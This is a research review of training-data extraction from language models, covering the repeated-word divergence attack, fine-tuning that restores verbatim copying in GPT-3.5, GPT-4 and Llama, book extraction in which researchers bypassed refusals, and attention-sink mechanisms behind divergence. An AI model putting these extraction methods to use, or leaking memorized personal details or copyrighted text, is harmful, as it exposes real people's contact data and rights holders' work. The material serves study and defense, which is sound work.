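Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged in roughly 69% of cases, and the Gemini 2.5 models in roughly 59%. When a model did not diverge, it often refused to repeat the content or was confused by the request. Google classified about 0.2% of the diverged text as memorized, and most of the memorized text was ordinary code or web content that appears in many places.

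So divergence was still common two years after the original discovery, in models with much more elaborate post-training, but copying was rare. The jazzsequence user's failed attempt on Gemini is weak evidence, because it consisted of a few tries on an unspecified version and the behaviour depends on the prompt and on chance.

The 0.2% is most likely a percentage of responses, though Google's wording isn't completely clear. In describing its method, Google writes that it determined how many of the diverged "outputs" match training data, which suggests a count of responses. It reports the result as a rate of "text emitted", which could mean tokens, but the description of the method is more specific.

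On that reading, Gemini 2.5 gave about 2,210 diverged responses (59% of 3,750 prompts), and 0.2% of those is four or five copied responses, or roughly one for every 850 prompts. If Google ran all 3,750 prompts on each model in the family, the count would be a multiple of this. With so few cases, the true rate among diverged responses could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, assuming the responses were independent.

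If the figure counts tokens instead, and each diverged response were 1,000 tokens long, the responses would contain 2.2 million tokens in total. About 4,400 tokens make up 0.2% of that, enough for 88 separate passages of 50 tokens. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone how many times Gemini copied something.

The 0.2% for Gemini and the 3% for ChatGPT come from experiments that differ in almost every respect that affects the number, so we can't conclude from them that Gemini is fifteen times safer.

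| | ChatGPT, 2023 | Gemini 2.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompts repeated | Words such as "poem" and "company" | 125 single-token characters |
| Copying rate | About 3% | About 0.2% |
| What the rate is a share of | Output tokens | Diverged responses, most likely |
| What the output was compared with | 9 terabytes of public text | Google's own training data |
| Shortest match that counted | 50 tokens | Not stated |

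The choice of what to repeat could alone account for a large difference, and nobody has shown whether single characters work well on Gemini. But Google could search its real training data, so its test should have missed less memorized text than a search of public text would.

The most comparable ChatGPT figure that counts responses is 16.9%, the share of generations containing memorized personal information. The share containing memorized text of any kind must have been at least that high. This figure makes the gap between the models look much larger than fifteenfold, but the comparison isn't fair either, because a personal detail can be much shorter than a copied passage. Gemini probably copied less often than ChatGPT, but the published numbers don't support any particular ratio.

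Gemini may also have copied little because it had memorized less text, rather than because its post-training was better at suppressing it. In a separate test, Google took over 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the models 50 tokens from each, and checked whether they completed the next 50. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models did so much less often than Google's earlier models. Google had also introduced new methods for filtering its training data and removing duplicates, which should reduce memorization.

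Google also reports that, in the completion test, its software found no personal information in these models' memorized outputs. Google doesn't give a separate figure for personal information in text that followed divergence.

A good result on this test also does not rule out extraction by other means. *Extracting books from production language models* reports 2025 experiments that used a different method and recovered some book text nearly word for word even from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, before it refused to continue.

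Developers can now run a ready-made version of the repeated-word test in garak, a tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The test uses the words "poem", "company", "book" and "a". Its main detector checks for divergence, so a positive result means that the model stopped repeating the word, which does not by itself show a leak. If Google's 0.2% counts responses, about 499 out of every 500 diverged responses from Gemini contained nothing that Google classified as memorized.

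## Tests of whether post-training removes memorized text or hides it

A model that rarely copies its training data may have lost the text or may still hold it. Nasr and colleagues could distinguish these cases for ChatGPT because the repeated-word attack had given them thousands of passages that the model had certainly memorized. They cut the last 50 tokens from each of the 1,000 longest passages, gave ChatGPT the rest, and checked whether it wrote the missing tokens.

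When given the beginnings of passages it had already written out word for word, ChatGPT completed 3.5% exactly and another 4% with at most about five tokens wrong. A standard memorization test would therefore have missed more than 90% of these passages. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the related model without a chat format, completed 75% exactly and 84% with at most five words wrong.

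Both models had memorized most of the same passages. OpenAI probably post-trained them on different data, so the passages most likely came from pretraining and survived post-training in both models. Nasr and colleagues think the passages survived because pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer than post-training. A model can forget memorized text, but this may take several passes through the new data.

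The comparison can't show that post-training removed nothing, because it tested only passages that ChatGPT had emitted. Any passage that post-training had completely erased could not have been in the sample. The 75% is also only the best available guess at how the true base model, which OpenAI never released, would have scored.

It is also unclear from this test whether the chat template alone accounts for ChatGPT's 3.5%.

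### Training an assistant to complete text again

The 2025 version of the paper adds a second attack, which changes the model instead of the prompt. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They trained the model on 1,000 examples of plain text completion so that it would go back to continuing whatever text it received. One set of examples came from random documents in The Pile, and another from passages that the repeated-word attack had extracted from ChatGPT.

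They then gave each model 1,000 short snippets of Wikipedia and measured how much of its output consisted of copied passages at least 50 tokens long. They did the same with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, which they fine-tuned themselves.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on random documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
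| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The GPT-4 result matters most because the repeated-word attack had failed on that model in 2023. GPT-4 had still memorized a lot of text, and $30 of fine-tuning was enough to make the model emit it.

Fine-tuning could have taught the models the text they later copied, so the researchers did not count any passage that was in the fine-tuning data. This exclusion made little difference. The GPT-3.5 model trained on extracted passages never produced 50 tokens in a row from them. For GPT-4, the overlap was 94 out of roughly 195,000 different 50-token sequences, and these were meaningless lists of letter pairs.

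The fine-tuned models still received each snippet inside a chat template and continued it, so the template alone doesn't prevent copying. Post-training protects against copying by teaching the model how to respond to the template, and a small amount of further training can undo this.

The 16.87% rate is a poor estimate of how often GPT-3.5's base model would copy memorized text. In the same test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rate was only 2.48%. Fine-tuning only on memorized passages probably made the model favor memorized text, as well as undoing its chat habits. Such fine-tuning is useful for finding out what a model has memorized, but it exaggerates how often the model would otherwise produce that text.

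Llama 2, the only model in the experiment with a public base version, gave less clear results. The base model copied training text in about 96 of 1,000 completions. The chat model copied none, though with a sample of this size its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Fine-tuning the chat model raised its share of copied tokens to 1.44%, compared with 4.11% for the base model.

Post-training may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuning may have only partly reversed the post-training. Nasr and colleagues raise the second possibility when they write that stronger attacks might recover more. The extracted passages had also come from ChatGPT, so they may have suited Llama 2 less well. Any study of this kind can prove that text is still in the model by extracting it once, but cannot prove that it has gone, however many attempts fail.

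The researchers also tried to recover particular documents by giving the fine-tuned models the beginning of each one. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote the next 50 tokens for over 75% of passages it was known to have memorized and about 4% of excerpts from published books. GPT-4 did so for about 6% of the book excerpts. The book figures are lower bounds, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the books were in the training data.

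### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Later work has concentrated on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 downloadable models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part, but an average over many books would obscure the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, had memorized some books entirely, and the researchers could get it to write out almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words.

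The most direct comparison of a model before and after post-training uses the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), because Meta released both versions. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same books. The base model reproduced much of the text and the post-trained model very little. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the post-trained model regained most of the base model's ability to reproduce the books. This is better evidence than the ChatGPT comparison because it includes the real base model and doesn't depend on passages the assistant had already emitted.

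Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned three commercial-scale models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, to write passages of fiction from plot summaries. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the longest run from any of the models was over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Murakami's work alone brought out text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

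The headline figure from this work, up to 85–90% for some books, is the share of a book's words that fall in any matching run of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Models tested on authors they had not been fine-tuned on averaged 48.5%, but about 77% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the matched words, or slightly under 3% of an average book. The share was far higher for some books. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

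As a control, Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with other material and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. They conclude that fine-tuning works by reconnecting a model with text from its pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf. This fits the earlier finding that extracted passages worked better than random documents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But machine-written stories also differ from novels in style, so overlap with pretraining may not be the only cause of the difference.

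Researchers can sometimes extract memorized text without fine-tuning the model. *Extracting books from production language models* describes tests in which researchers only sent prompts to four commercial models. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered from each model in one run, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
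|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the book. The researchers had to bypass initial refusals from the other two models. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing.

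The researchers used different settings for each model, so, as they note, these figures can't be used to rank the models. The book is also not typical. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and even then most runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

GPT-4.1's figure of 4% is low mainly because the model reproduced much of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The researchers recovered more of the text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals. The 4% therefore understates how much GPT-4.1 had memorized, as the 3.5% did for ChatGPT.

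### Exploits and vulnerabilities

The researchers who discovered the repeated-word attack explain its wider importance with a distinction from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is one way of attacking it. Suppose a bug makes a website run any database command typed into its name field. A filter that rejects names containing "drop table" would stop one well-known exploit, but the site would still run every other command.

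Nasr and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had two vulnerabilities, that it had memorized a lot of text and that it could diverge, and that the repeated-word prompt exploited both. Blocking the prompt fixes neither. As this account would predict, Dropbox succeeded with other repetitive prompts after OpenAI added its filter. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues write that OpenAI had patched their particular attack but that the general problem of divergence remained.

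The two flaws can occur separately. All 12 open models that the researchers asked to repeat a word diverged, some of them most of the time, but they almost never went on to produce memorized text. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, this happened in less than 0.14% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 responses, and 0.35% of the tokens in those responses were copied. (That test counted tokens, which is some reason to think that Google's 0.2% for later Gemini models, from a test of the same size, does too.)

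Reducing memorization itself is harder than adding a filter. Removing duplicate documents from the training data had only a small effect in Pythia, a family of open models trained both with and without this step. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Nasr and colleagues estimated that removing duplicates cut the number of extractable sequences by only about 5%. The share of output that was copied rose from 0.45% to 0.58%. They suspect that the method of finding duplicates was too coarse.

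They also argue that a developer who runs a standard memorization test only on the finished assistant may find almost nothing, as happened with the 3.5% result. The same test on the base model would probably have found the problem. Outsiders couldn't test ChatGPT's base model, so they had no good way to check its privacy until someone happened to find a prompt that worked.

### Whether a base model's faults count against the product

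A company could object that people use its assistant, not its base model. Any base model trained on the web can write hate speech, and nobody would hold this against an assistant that reliably doesn't. The researchers raise this objection and partly accept it, since post-training is meant to prevent such behavior. They recommend testing the base model, the assistant, and the whole system with its filters, because a good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for the others.

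The objection depends on the word "reliably", and ChatGPT seemed reliable because ordinary extraction prompts had produced almost no memorized text. OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had noticed that the model could emit training data so often. These observations were decent evidence about everyday use but poor evidence about how the model would respond to an unusual prompt.

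There is also evidence that models rarely copy training data in everyday use, even without post-training. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, distinguish what a model can reproduce from what it tends to reproduce when nobody is trying to extract anything. They tested three open base models whose training data they could search in full. The models produced complete copies of 50 tokens or more in at most 0.03% of outputs when prompted with natural sentences absent from the training data, and in 0.14% to 0.52% when prompted with the true beginnings of training documents. The low rate of copying by assistants in ordinary conversations may therefore be partly due to the prompts as well as to post-training.

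*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that word-for-word copying of pretraining data is overrated as a threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in training. Exact extraction usually requires repetition, and much of the text repeated on the web is boilerplate. Most of what the attack extracted from ChatGPT fits this description. But contact details can also be repeated across many pages, and the attack recovered those of dozens of real people.

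Developers could also try to improve the suppression. *ParaPO* (2025) describes post-training designed to reduce verbatim copying and applies it to both base models and models that already follow instructions. Unlike methods that try to make a model forget chosen documents, this training doesn't need a list of what to suppress. A lower copying rate would benefit users, but it would have to persist after further fine-tuning before anyone could conclude that the text had been removed.

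Someone who uses an assistant to write e-mails has little to fear from memorized text that only a determined attacker can reach, but a person whose phone number is in the model has more reason to worry. For copyright, the text's presence in the model may matter even if it is hard to extract. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", as Liu and colleagues recount. A German court has since ruled against the company, finding that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed.

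Barmina and colleagues also report one result that is less reassuring than the rest. When they gave the models only the token that marks the start of a document, the models copied about as much as they did from true beginnings, or more, in three of four combinations of model and training data. Most of the copied text was licences, code and templates. A chat user can't normally put a model in this position, because the chat template always comes first. But if a long repetition works like the start of a new document, as Nasr and colleagues suspect, the repeated-word attack puts the model in a very similar position.

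## Theory: why a long repetition can erase the prompt

Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much as the end-of-text token does, so that it continues as if a new document had begun. If so, the model would disregard the chat template and the request to repeat the word, because it learned in pretraining to disregard text that comes before an end-of-text token.

They offer two measurements in support. One is that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chance of continuing to repeat a one-token word drops suddenly after about 250 repeats, while words of more than one token show no such drop even after several thousand. An unbroken run of one token clearly affects the model in an unusual way, but any mechanism sensitive to such runs would produce the same curve, whether or not it involves a fresh start.

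The other measurement was made in LLaMA 7B, which also diverges after a long repetition but doesn't emit training data. For each token, a model computes a list of numbers called a query, which helps determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers repeated one token many times and measured the cosine similarity between its queries in the last layer and the query of the beginning-of-sequence token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It rose rapidly as the token was repeated, but not in ordinary text that LLaMA had generated.

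Similar queries make it plausible that the model is making a fresh start, but they don't prove it. A model computes its queries and next-token probabilities from the same internal state, so similar states produce similar probabilities. But a query can leave out some of that state's information, so similar queries don't guarantee similar predictions. Comparing the next-token probabilities would be a better test.

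A fresh start also wouldn't explain why ChatGPT emitted so much memorized text while LLaMA 7B emitted none. Nasr and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times. When they ran an extraction attack on models that other researchers had trained with different numbers of passes through the data, more passes led to more extractable text.

### How attention dilutes a prompt

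Later work gives a reason why a long run could have this effect, starting from a basic property of attention. A transformer, the design behind the GPT, LLaMA and Gemini models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For the current token, a head gives every token so far a score s, including the current token itself, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

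weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_N))

The head then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the current token's vector. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

Because the weights add up to 1, every new token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose that the prompt has k tokens, that n repeats follow it, and that all scores lie between −M and M. The prompt's share is largest when every prompt token scores M and every repeat scores −M, so

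prompt's share ≤ k·e^M / (k·e^M + n·e^(−M)) = k / (k + n·e^(−2M))

If k and M stay fixed, the prompt's share of the average goes to zero as n grows, even though the whole prompt remains in the context. For a 20-token prompt and equal scores (M = 0), the share is 20/270, or about 7%, after 250 repeats and 20/1,020, or about 2%, after 1,000.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove more generally that each token's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n if the scores stay within fixed limits, as they do in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out as the sets grew.

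### The convergence theorem

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) apply this result to repeated words. They consider an input of k prompt tokens followed by n copies of a token such as "poem". They prove that as n grows, the model's vector for the last copy gets arbitrarily close to its vector for a single "poem" with nothing before it.

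To prove the one-layer case, let v be the repeated token's vector and w the prompt's share of attention. A lone token can attend only to itself, so its average is exactly v. In the long input, the repeats together contribute (1 − w)·v, however the head divides its attention among them, and the prompt contributes the rest. The two averages therefore differ by at most 2·r·w, where r is the length of the longest vector. Since w shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the difference does too.

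Deeper layers are more complicated, because the early repeats still carry traces of the prompt and later repeats can pick these up. Yona and colleagues assume that each layer can magnify a difference by at most a fixed factor. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tracks the traces for two different prompts followed by the same arbitrary text. In the long run, the difference the prompt makes to the final vector shrinks at least as fast as (log t)^(L−1)/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and L is the number of layers. The traces slow the decay, but the difference still goes to zero.

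*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the input is only copies of one token, with no prompt before them, then within each layer the vectors at all positions are exactly the same. Attention averages these vectors, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector, whatever the weights. A model of this kind therefore makes the same prediction after one "poem" as after a thousand.

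These results depend on how a model represents position. LLaMA uses position only when it computes attention scores, and Yona's and Gu's proofs both require this. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so two copies of "poem" enter the first layer with different vectors. GPT-3 does the same, according to Gu and colleagues. OpenAI has not published the design of the 2023 ChatGPT model, so the convergence theorem may not strictly apply to it.

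### What this would mean for an assistant

The theorem is about vectors, so any consequence for the assistant persona is an inference. The k prompt tokens include the user's instruction to repeat the word and the chat template, which the model relies on to respond as an assistant. If a long run of "poem" leaves the model in almost the same state as a single "poem", the prompt tokens have little influence on the next token. The model should then continue as it would after "poem" at the start of a document.

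This would also explain why the repeated word influenced what ChatGPT wrote next. A document that opens with "book" is likely to be about books, whereas an end-of-text token doesn't indicate the next document's subject.

Some evidence suggests that instructions lose influence in ordinary conversations too. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots, each with its own instructions in the system prompt, talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, which the researchers attribute partly to attention decay. Xiang found that raising a model's attention to an instruction made the model follow it better, but the model also started to echo it. Trying this on a repeated-word prompt would be a good test of whether dilution contributes to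 divergence.

The inference is weaker when the repetition is in the user's message, because the chat template then puts the assistant's label after the repeats, so they have not diluted it when the reply begins. The theorem best fits the original attack, in which ChatGPT itself wrote most of the repetitions.

### Whether a few hundred repeats are enough

The theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity, but ChatGPT diverged after a few hundred repeats. How fast the prompt's share has to fall depends on the spread between the highest and lowest scores, which is 2M in the bound above. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found averages of 5.69 and 5.82. Xiang found a median of 17 to 18 in early layers of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and much larger spreads in its deep layers. The bound for a 20-token prompt is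 then as follows.

| Spread of scores | Largest possible share after 250 repeats | Largest possible share after 1,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal scores) | 7% | 2% |
| 5.69 (average in Gemma 2B) | 96% | 86% |
| 17 (early layers of Pythia-160m) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a spread of 5.69, the bound falls to 7% only after about 74,000 repeats. The real share can be far below the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee noticeable dilution at the lengths where models diverge. Xiang himself calls his theorem uninformative at the lengths he measured.

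Equal scores are also unrealistic because many heads put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) calls such a token an attention sink and reports that it often received over half of all attention in most layers, even in inputs of 4,096 tokens. This token belongs to the prompt, so the prompt's total share in those heads is far above 2%. But Gu and colleagues found that a sink adds little to the average, so the instruction could still have very little influence.

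Measurements inside models are better evidence than the bound. Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 a short prefix followed by 500 copies of words such as "cat" and "dog". The first attention layer's output clearly approached its output for the word alone, but the test didn't cover deeper layers. Xiang measured how much of a prompt's effect remained in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models as they read ordinary Wikipedia text. Beyond the first few layers, the effect shrank roughly as t^(−0.6), so ten times as much text left about a quarter of the effect.

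Limited numerical precision could also make a result about infinitely long sequences matter at short lengths. Computers round the numbers in a vector, so two vectors that differ by less than the rounding error are the same in practice. Yona and colleagues built on *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which tested Gemma 7B on counting the ones in a sequence. The paper compared the model's final vectors for sequences that differed by a single extra one. At around 50 digits, the difference was already close to the limit of precision. This shows that the model was losing track of the count, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the question.

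Another experiment by Barbero and colleagues counts against the idea that a run erases everything before it. They asked Gemini 1.5 to report either the first digit of a zero followed by many ones, or the last digit of many ones followed by a zero. The model did considerably better when the zero came first. When the zero came last, Gemini began to answer "one" at only about 300 digits. They point out that information from an early token can reach the final vector by many routes, because every later token can pass it on.

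Researchers also disagree about how much harm length does by itself. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a model whose attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads, rose from 4.44 to 7.07 nats as the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. This is equivalent to going from an even split over about 85 tokens to one over about 1,180. Making attention more concentrated substantially helped the model find information in long inputs. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) concludes that competing content causes most of the performance loss on such tasks as inputs grow. The content of the text after the prompt may therefore matter more than the length of that text.

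### Why dilution cannot be the whole cause

Words made of several tokens give the clearest evidence that dilution of the prompt can't by itself make a model stop repeating. The bound doesn't depend on which tokens follow the prompt, so a two-token word should dilute the prompt faster, because each repetition adds two tokens. With equal scores and a 20-token prompt, the prompt keeps 7% of the attention after 250 repeats of a one-token word and 0.3% after 3,000 repeats of a two-token word. Yet gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped repeating one-token words and kept repeating multi-token words with near certainty.

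Losing the instruction might not end a repetition, since repetitions tend to sustain themselves. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) relates this tendency to a learned habit of copying from the context. In an example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), researchers gave a model a passage that kept repeating a sentence about a cemetery, with no instruction to repeat it. The probabilities of the repeated words quickly rose until the repetition was nearly certain to continue. Similarly, a model that has lost its instruction after 250 copies of "poem" can still imitate those copies.

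Ordinary long replies also dilute the prompt, but assistants don't usually switch partway through to unrelated text such as legal disclaimers. This is probably because the reply preserves the prompt's cues. Xiang found that the language of a prompt could still be recovered from the text a model then wrote, even though its direct trace in the vectors faded. Similarly, several paragraphs in an assistant's voice make more text in that voice likely. A thousand copies of "poem" provide no such cue, though the same is true of a two-token word.

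The convergence theorem can account for the difference between one-token and two-token words, because its proof requires every repeat to have the same vector. Repeating a two-token word produces an average of two different vectors, so the last token's representation need not approach that of the same token standing alone. The model can still copy the alternating pattern. With a one-token word, the model's state loses information about both the instruction and the repetition. It resembles the state after a single "poem", and few documents that open with "poem" go on to repeat it.

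This account goes beyond what Yona and colleagues prove, but a result from Barbero and colleagues fits it. When they asked Gemma 7B to copy a long string of ones, the vectors for strings of slightly different lengths became almost identical. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

The theorem doesn't explain why divergence is so sudden. With equal scores, the prompt's share falls gradually, from 7% at 250 repeats to 4% at 500, while the chance of another repetition dropped from 90% to almost nothing soon after 250. The theorem also doesn't explain why some words made ChatGPT diverge much less often than others, since it applies to every one-token word. Both observations suggest that some part of the model responds sharply once a run is long enough, and responds more strongly to some tokens than to others.

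## Experiments inside open models

Yona and colleagues found a small group of neurons in LLaMA-2 that may explain why repeated-word attacks work. These neurons normally help create the model's attention sink, but a long run of one token also activates them. Researchers could find them because LLaMA-2 is an open model, so anyone can read and change the numbers inside it. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT, so any conclusions about ChatGPT from these experiments are inferred from other models.

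### Why models develop attention sinks

An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head that is only useful occasionally must still attend to something the rest of the time. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the example of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. At other tokens, it puts its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token, which adds very little to the head's output and so effectively switches the head off. Similarly, one head in Llama 2 7B is active on code but attends to the first token in ordinary prose.

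Ran-Milo proves that a sink is unavoidable in a simplified version of this situation. The model has to output the average of the earlier tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model with standard attention can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. Otherwise some attention would fall on tokens with content, and the model could output zero only by discarding that content, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A kind of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can do the task without a sink.

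*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that sinks form when many positions must produce an output but have nothing useful to attend to. In a single run of a small model, the sink's measured strength was 0.095 when 15% of positions held random content and 0.438 when half did.

Real models may not need sinks to write well. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied sinks and the unusually large vectors that normally occur at the same tokens. They could suppress either one without making a model worse at predicting text, and concluded that the two occur together because of common design choices.

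### The circuit in LLaMA-2

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the vector and uses it to scale a fixed pattern, which the block adds to the vector. Yona and colleagues traced the sink in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 through three steps:

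1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Heads in this layer prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it has to attend to itself, and its vector comes out looking different from all the others. The difference is so clear that a single neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones. The mark doesn't depend on which token comes first.
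2. Two neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block, numbers 7890 and 10411, respond to the mark and add very large values to the vector.
3. Heads in later layers attend heavily to the enlarged vector.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the third step follows from the second. Before a layer uses a vector, it rescales it to a standard size. If one number in the vector is huge, rescaling makes all the others tiny. In LLaMA-2, the largest number in the first token's rescaled vector was about 260 times the average. The next layer therefore works with almost the same vector whatever the token was, and many attention heads have queries that match it.

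The first layer detects when a token has no different tokens to attend to, not the token's position. This is true of the first token and nearly true of the last token in a long run of "poem", because almost every token before it is also "poem". The first layer therefore marks both tokens in nearly the same way, as the convergence theorem predicts, and the neurons in the second layer enlarge the repeated token's vector as if it were the first token's. Yona and colleagues found that the vector grew with the number of repeats until it was about as large as the beginning-of-sequence token's.

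The repeated tokens then receive much more attention than they should. Yona and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model's normal processing and makes it diverge, but they don't trace the disruption through the later layers to the choice of the next token.

### Switching the neurons off and repairing them

To test whether these neurons enlarge the vectors, the researchers set the neurons' output to zero and ran LLaMA-2 on 1,200 repeats of each of six tokens. The large vectors shrank, both for the repeated tokens and for the beginning-of-sequence token. The test gave the same result in three other models, each with its own set of neurons. This is good causal evidence that one mechanism enlarges the vectors for both kinds of token. The test measured only the vectors, so it provides no evidence about what the models write.

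| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Neurons identified |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

The last two models in the table were post-trained, so post-training doesn't necessarily remove the circuit. Llama 3 needed nearly nine times as many repeats as LLaMA-1, but there is only one figure per model, and the number could vary with the repeated word. All four figures exceed the roughly 250 repeats after which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped repeating one-token words.

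Setting the neurons to zero is a poor fix because it also removes the normal sink at the first token. Yona and colleagues instead recorded a sink neuron's output at the second token, where there should be no sink, and set the neuron to that value at every later position. The first token remains a sink, and that neuron can no longer turn any other token into one.

The edit prevented divergence in the examples the researchers tried, but they did not report how often it works. This result is the most direct evidence that the circuit affects what a model writes, since the edit changes the output of one of the more than 10,000 neurons in that layer.

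Yona and colleagues also checked whether the edit damaged the models, using five standard benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of 1.83 points for LLaMA-1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. LLaMA-2's scores moved slightly in both directions, while Mistral's fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. They call the changes negligible, which seems fair for LLaMA-2 but a little generous for Mistral. They give no benchmark results for Llama 3.

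Some sequences of non-identical tokens trigger the same circuit, so blocking exact repetition does not remove the fault.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Two studies from 2026 support the first half of this account. Li and colleagues also found neuron 7890 in LLaMA-2, by looking for neurons with unusually large weights. When they prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. They attribute this to averaging, which cancels out much of what is distinctive in varied vectors but leaves identical vectors unchanged. They suggest that this is why repeated tokens behave like first tokens, although they did not test repeated tokens.

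In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave each of five open base models 64 copies of one token with no beginning-of-sequence token. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the vectors were enlarged at every position. When the researchers put one different token near the start, the enlargement disappeared at the positions after that token.

This result helps explain why a repeated-word attack takes so many repeats. The prompt contains many different tokens, which affect the average until the repeats greatly outnumber them. The result is also consistent with ChatGPT's failure to diverge on two-token words.

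Kiya and colleagues also forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. They then measured the share of attention heads in which that token received more than 30% of the attention on average. The share rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, but only from about 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. The repeated-token results were also weaker in Mistral and in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and depended more on which tokens the researchers used. The mechanism therefore exists in several model families, but its strength varies a lot between them.

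Other work complicates the idea that repeated tokens become attention sinks. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), Fu, Song and colleagues gave several models inputs such as "the the the". Llama 2 lost its sink entirely, and its attention spread across the repeats, with somewhat more going to nearby ones. Kiya and colleagues saw the same spread even though the vectors were enlarged. This is compatible with Yona's results. If every token looks like a first token, none stands out, and since the attention weights add up to 1, hundreds of repeats can't each receive half of the attention. When the input also contains a prompt, the repeats as a group can still take attention away from it.

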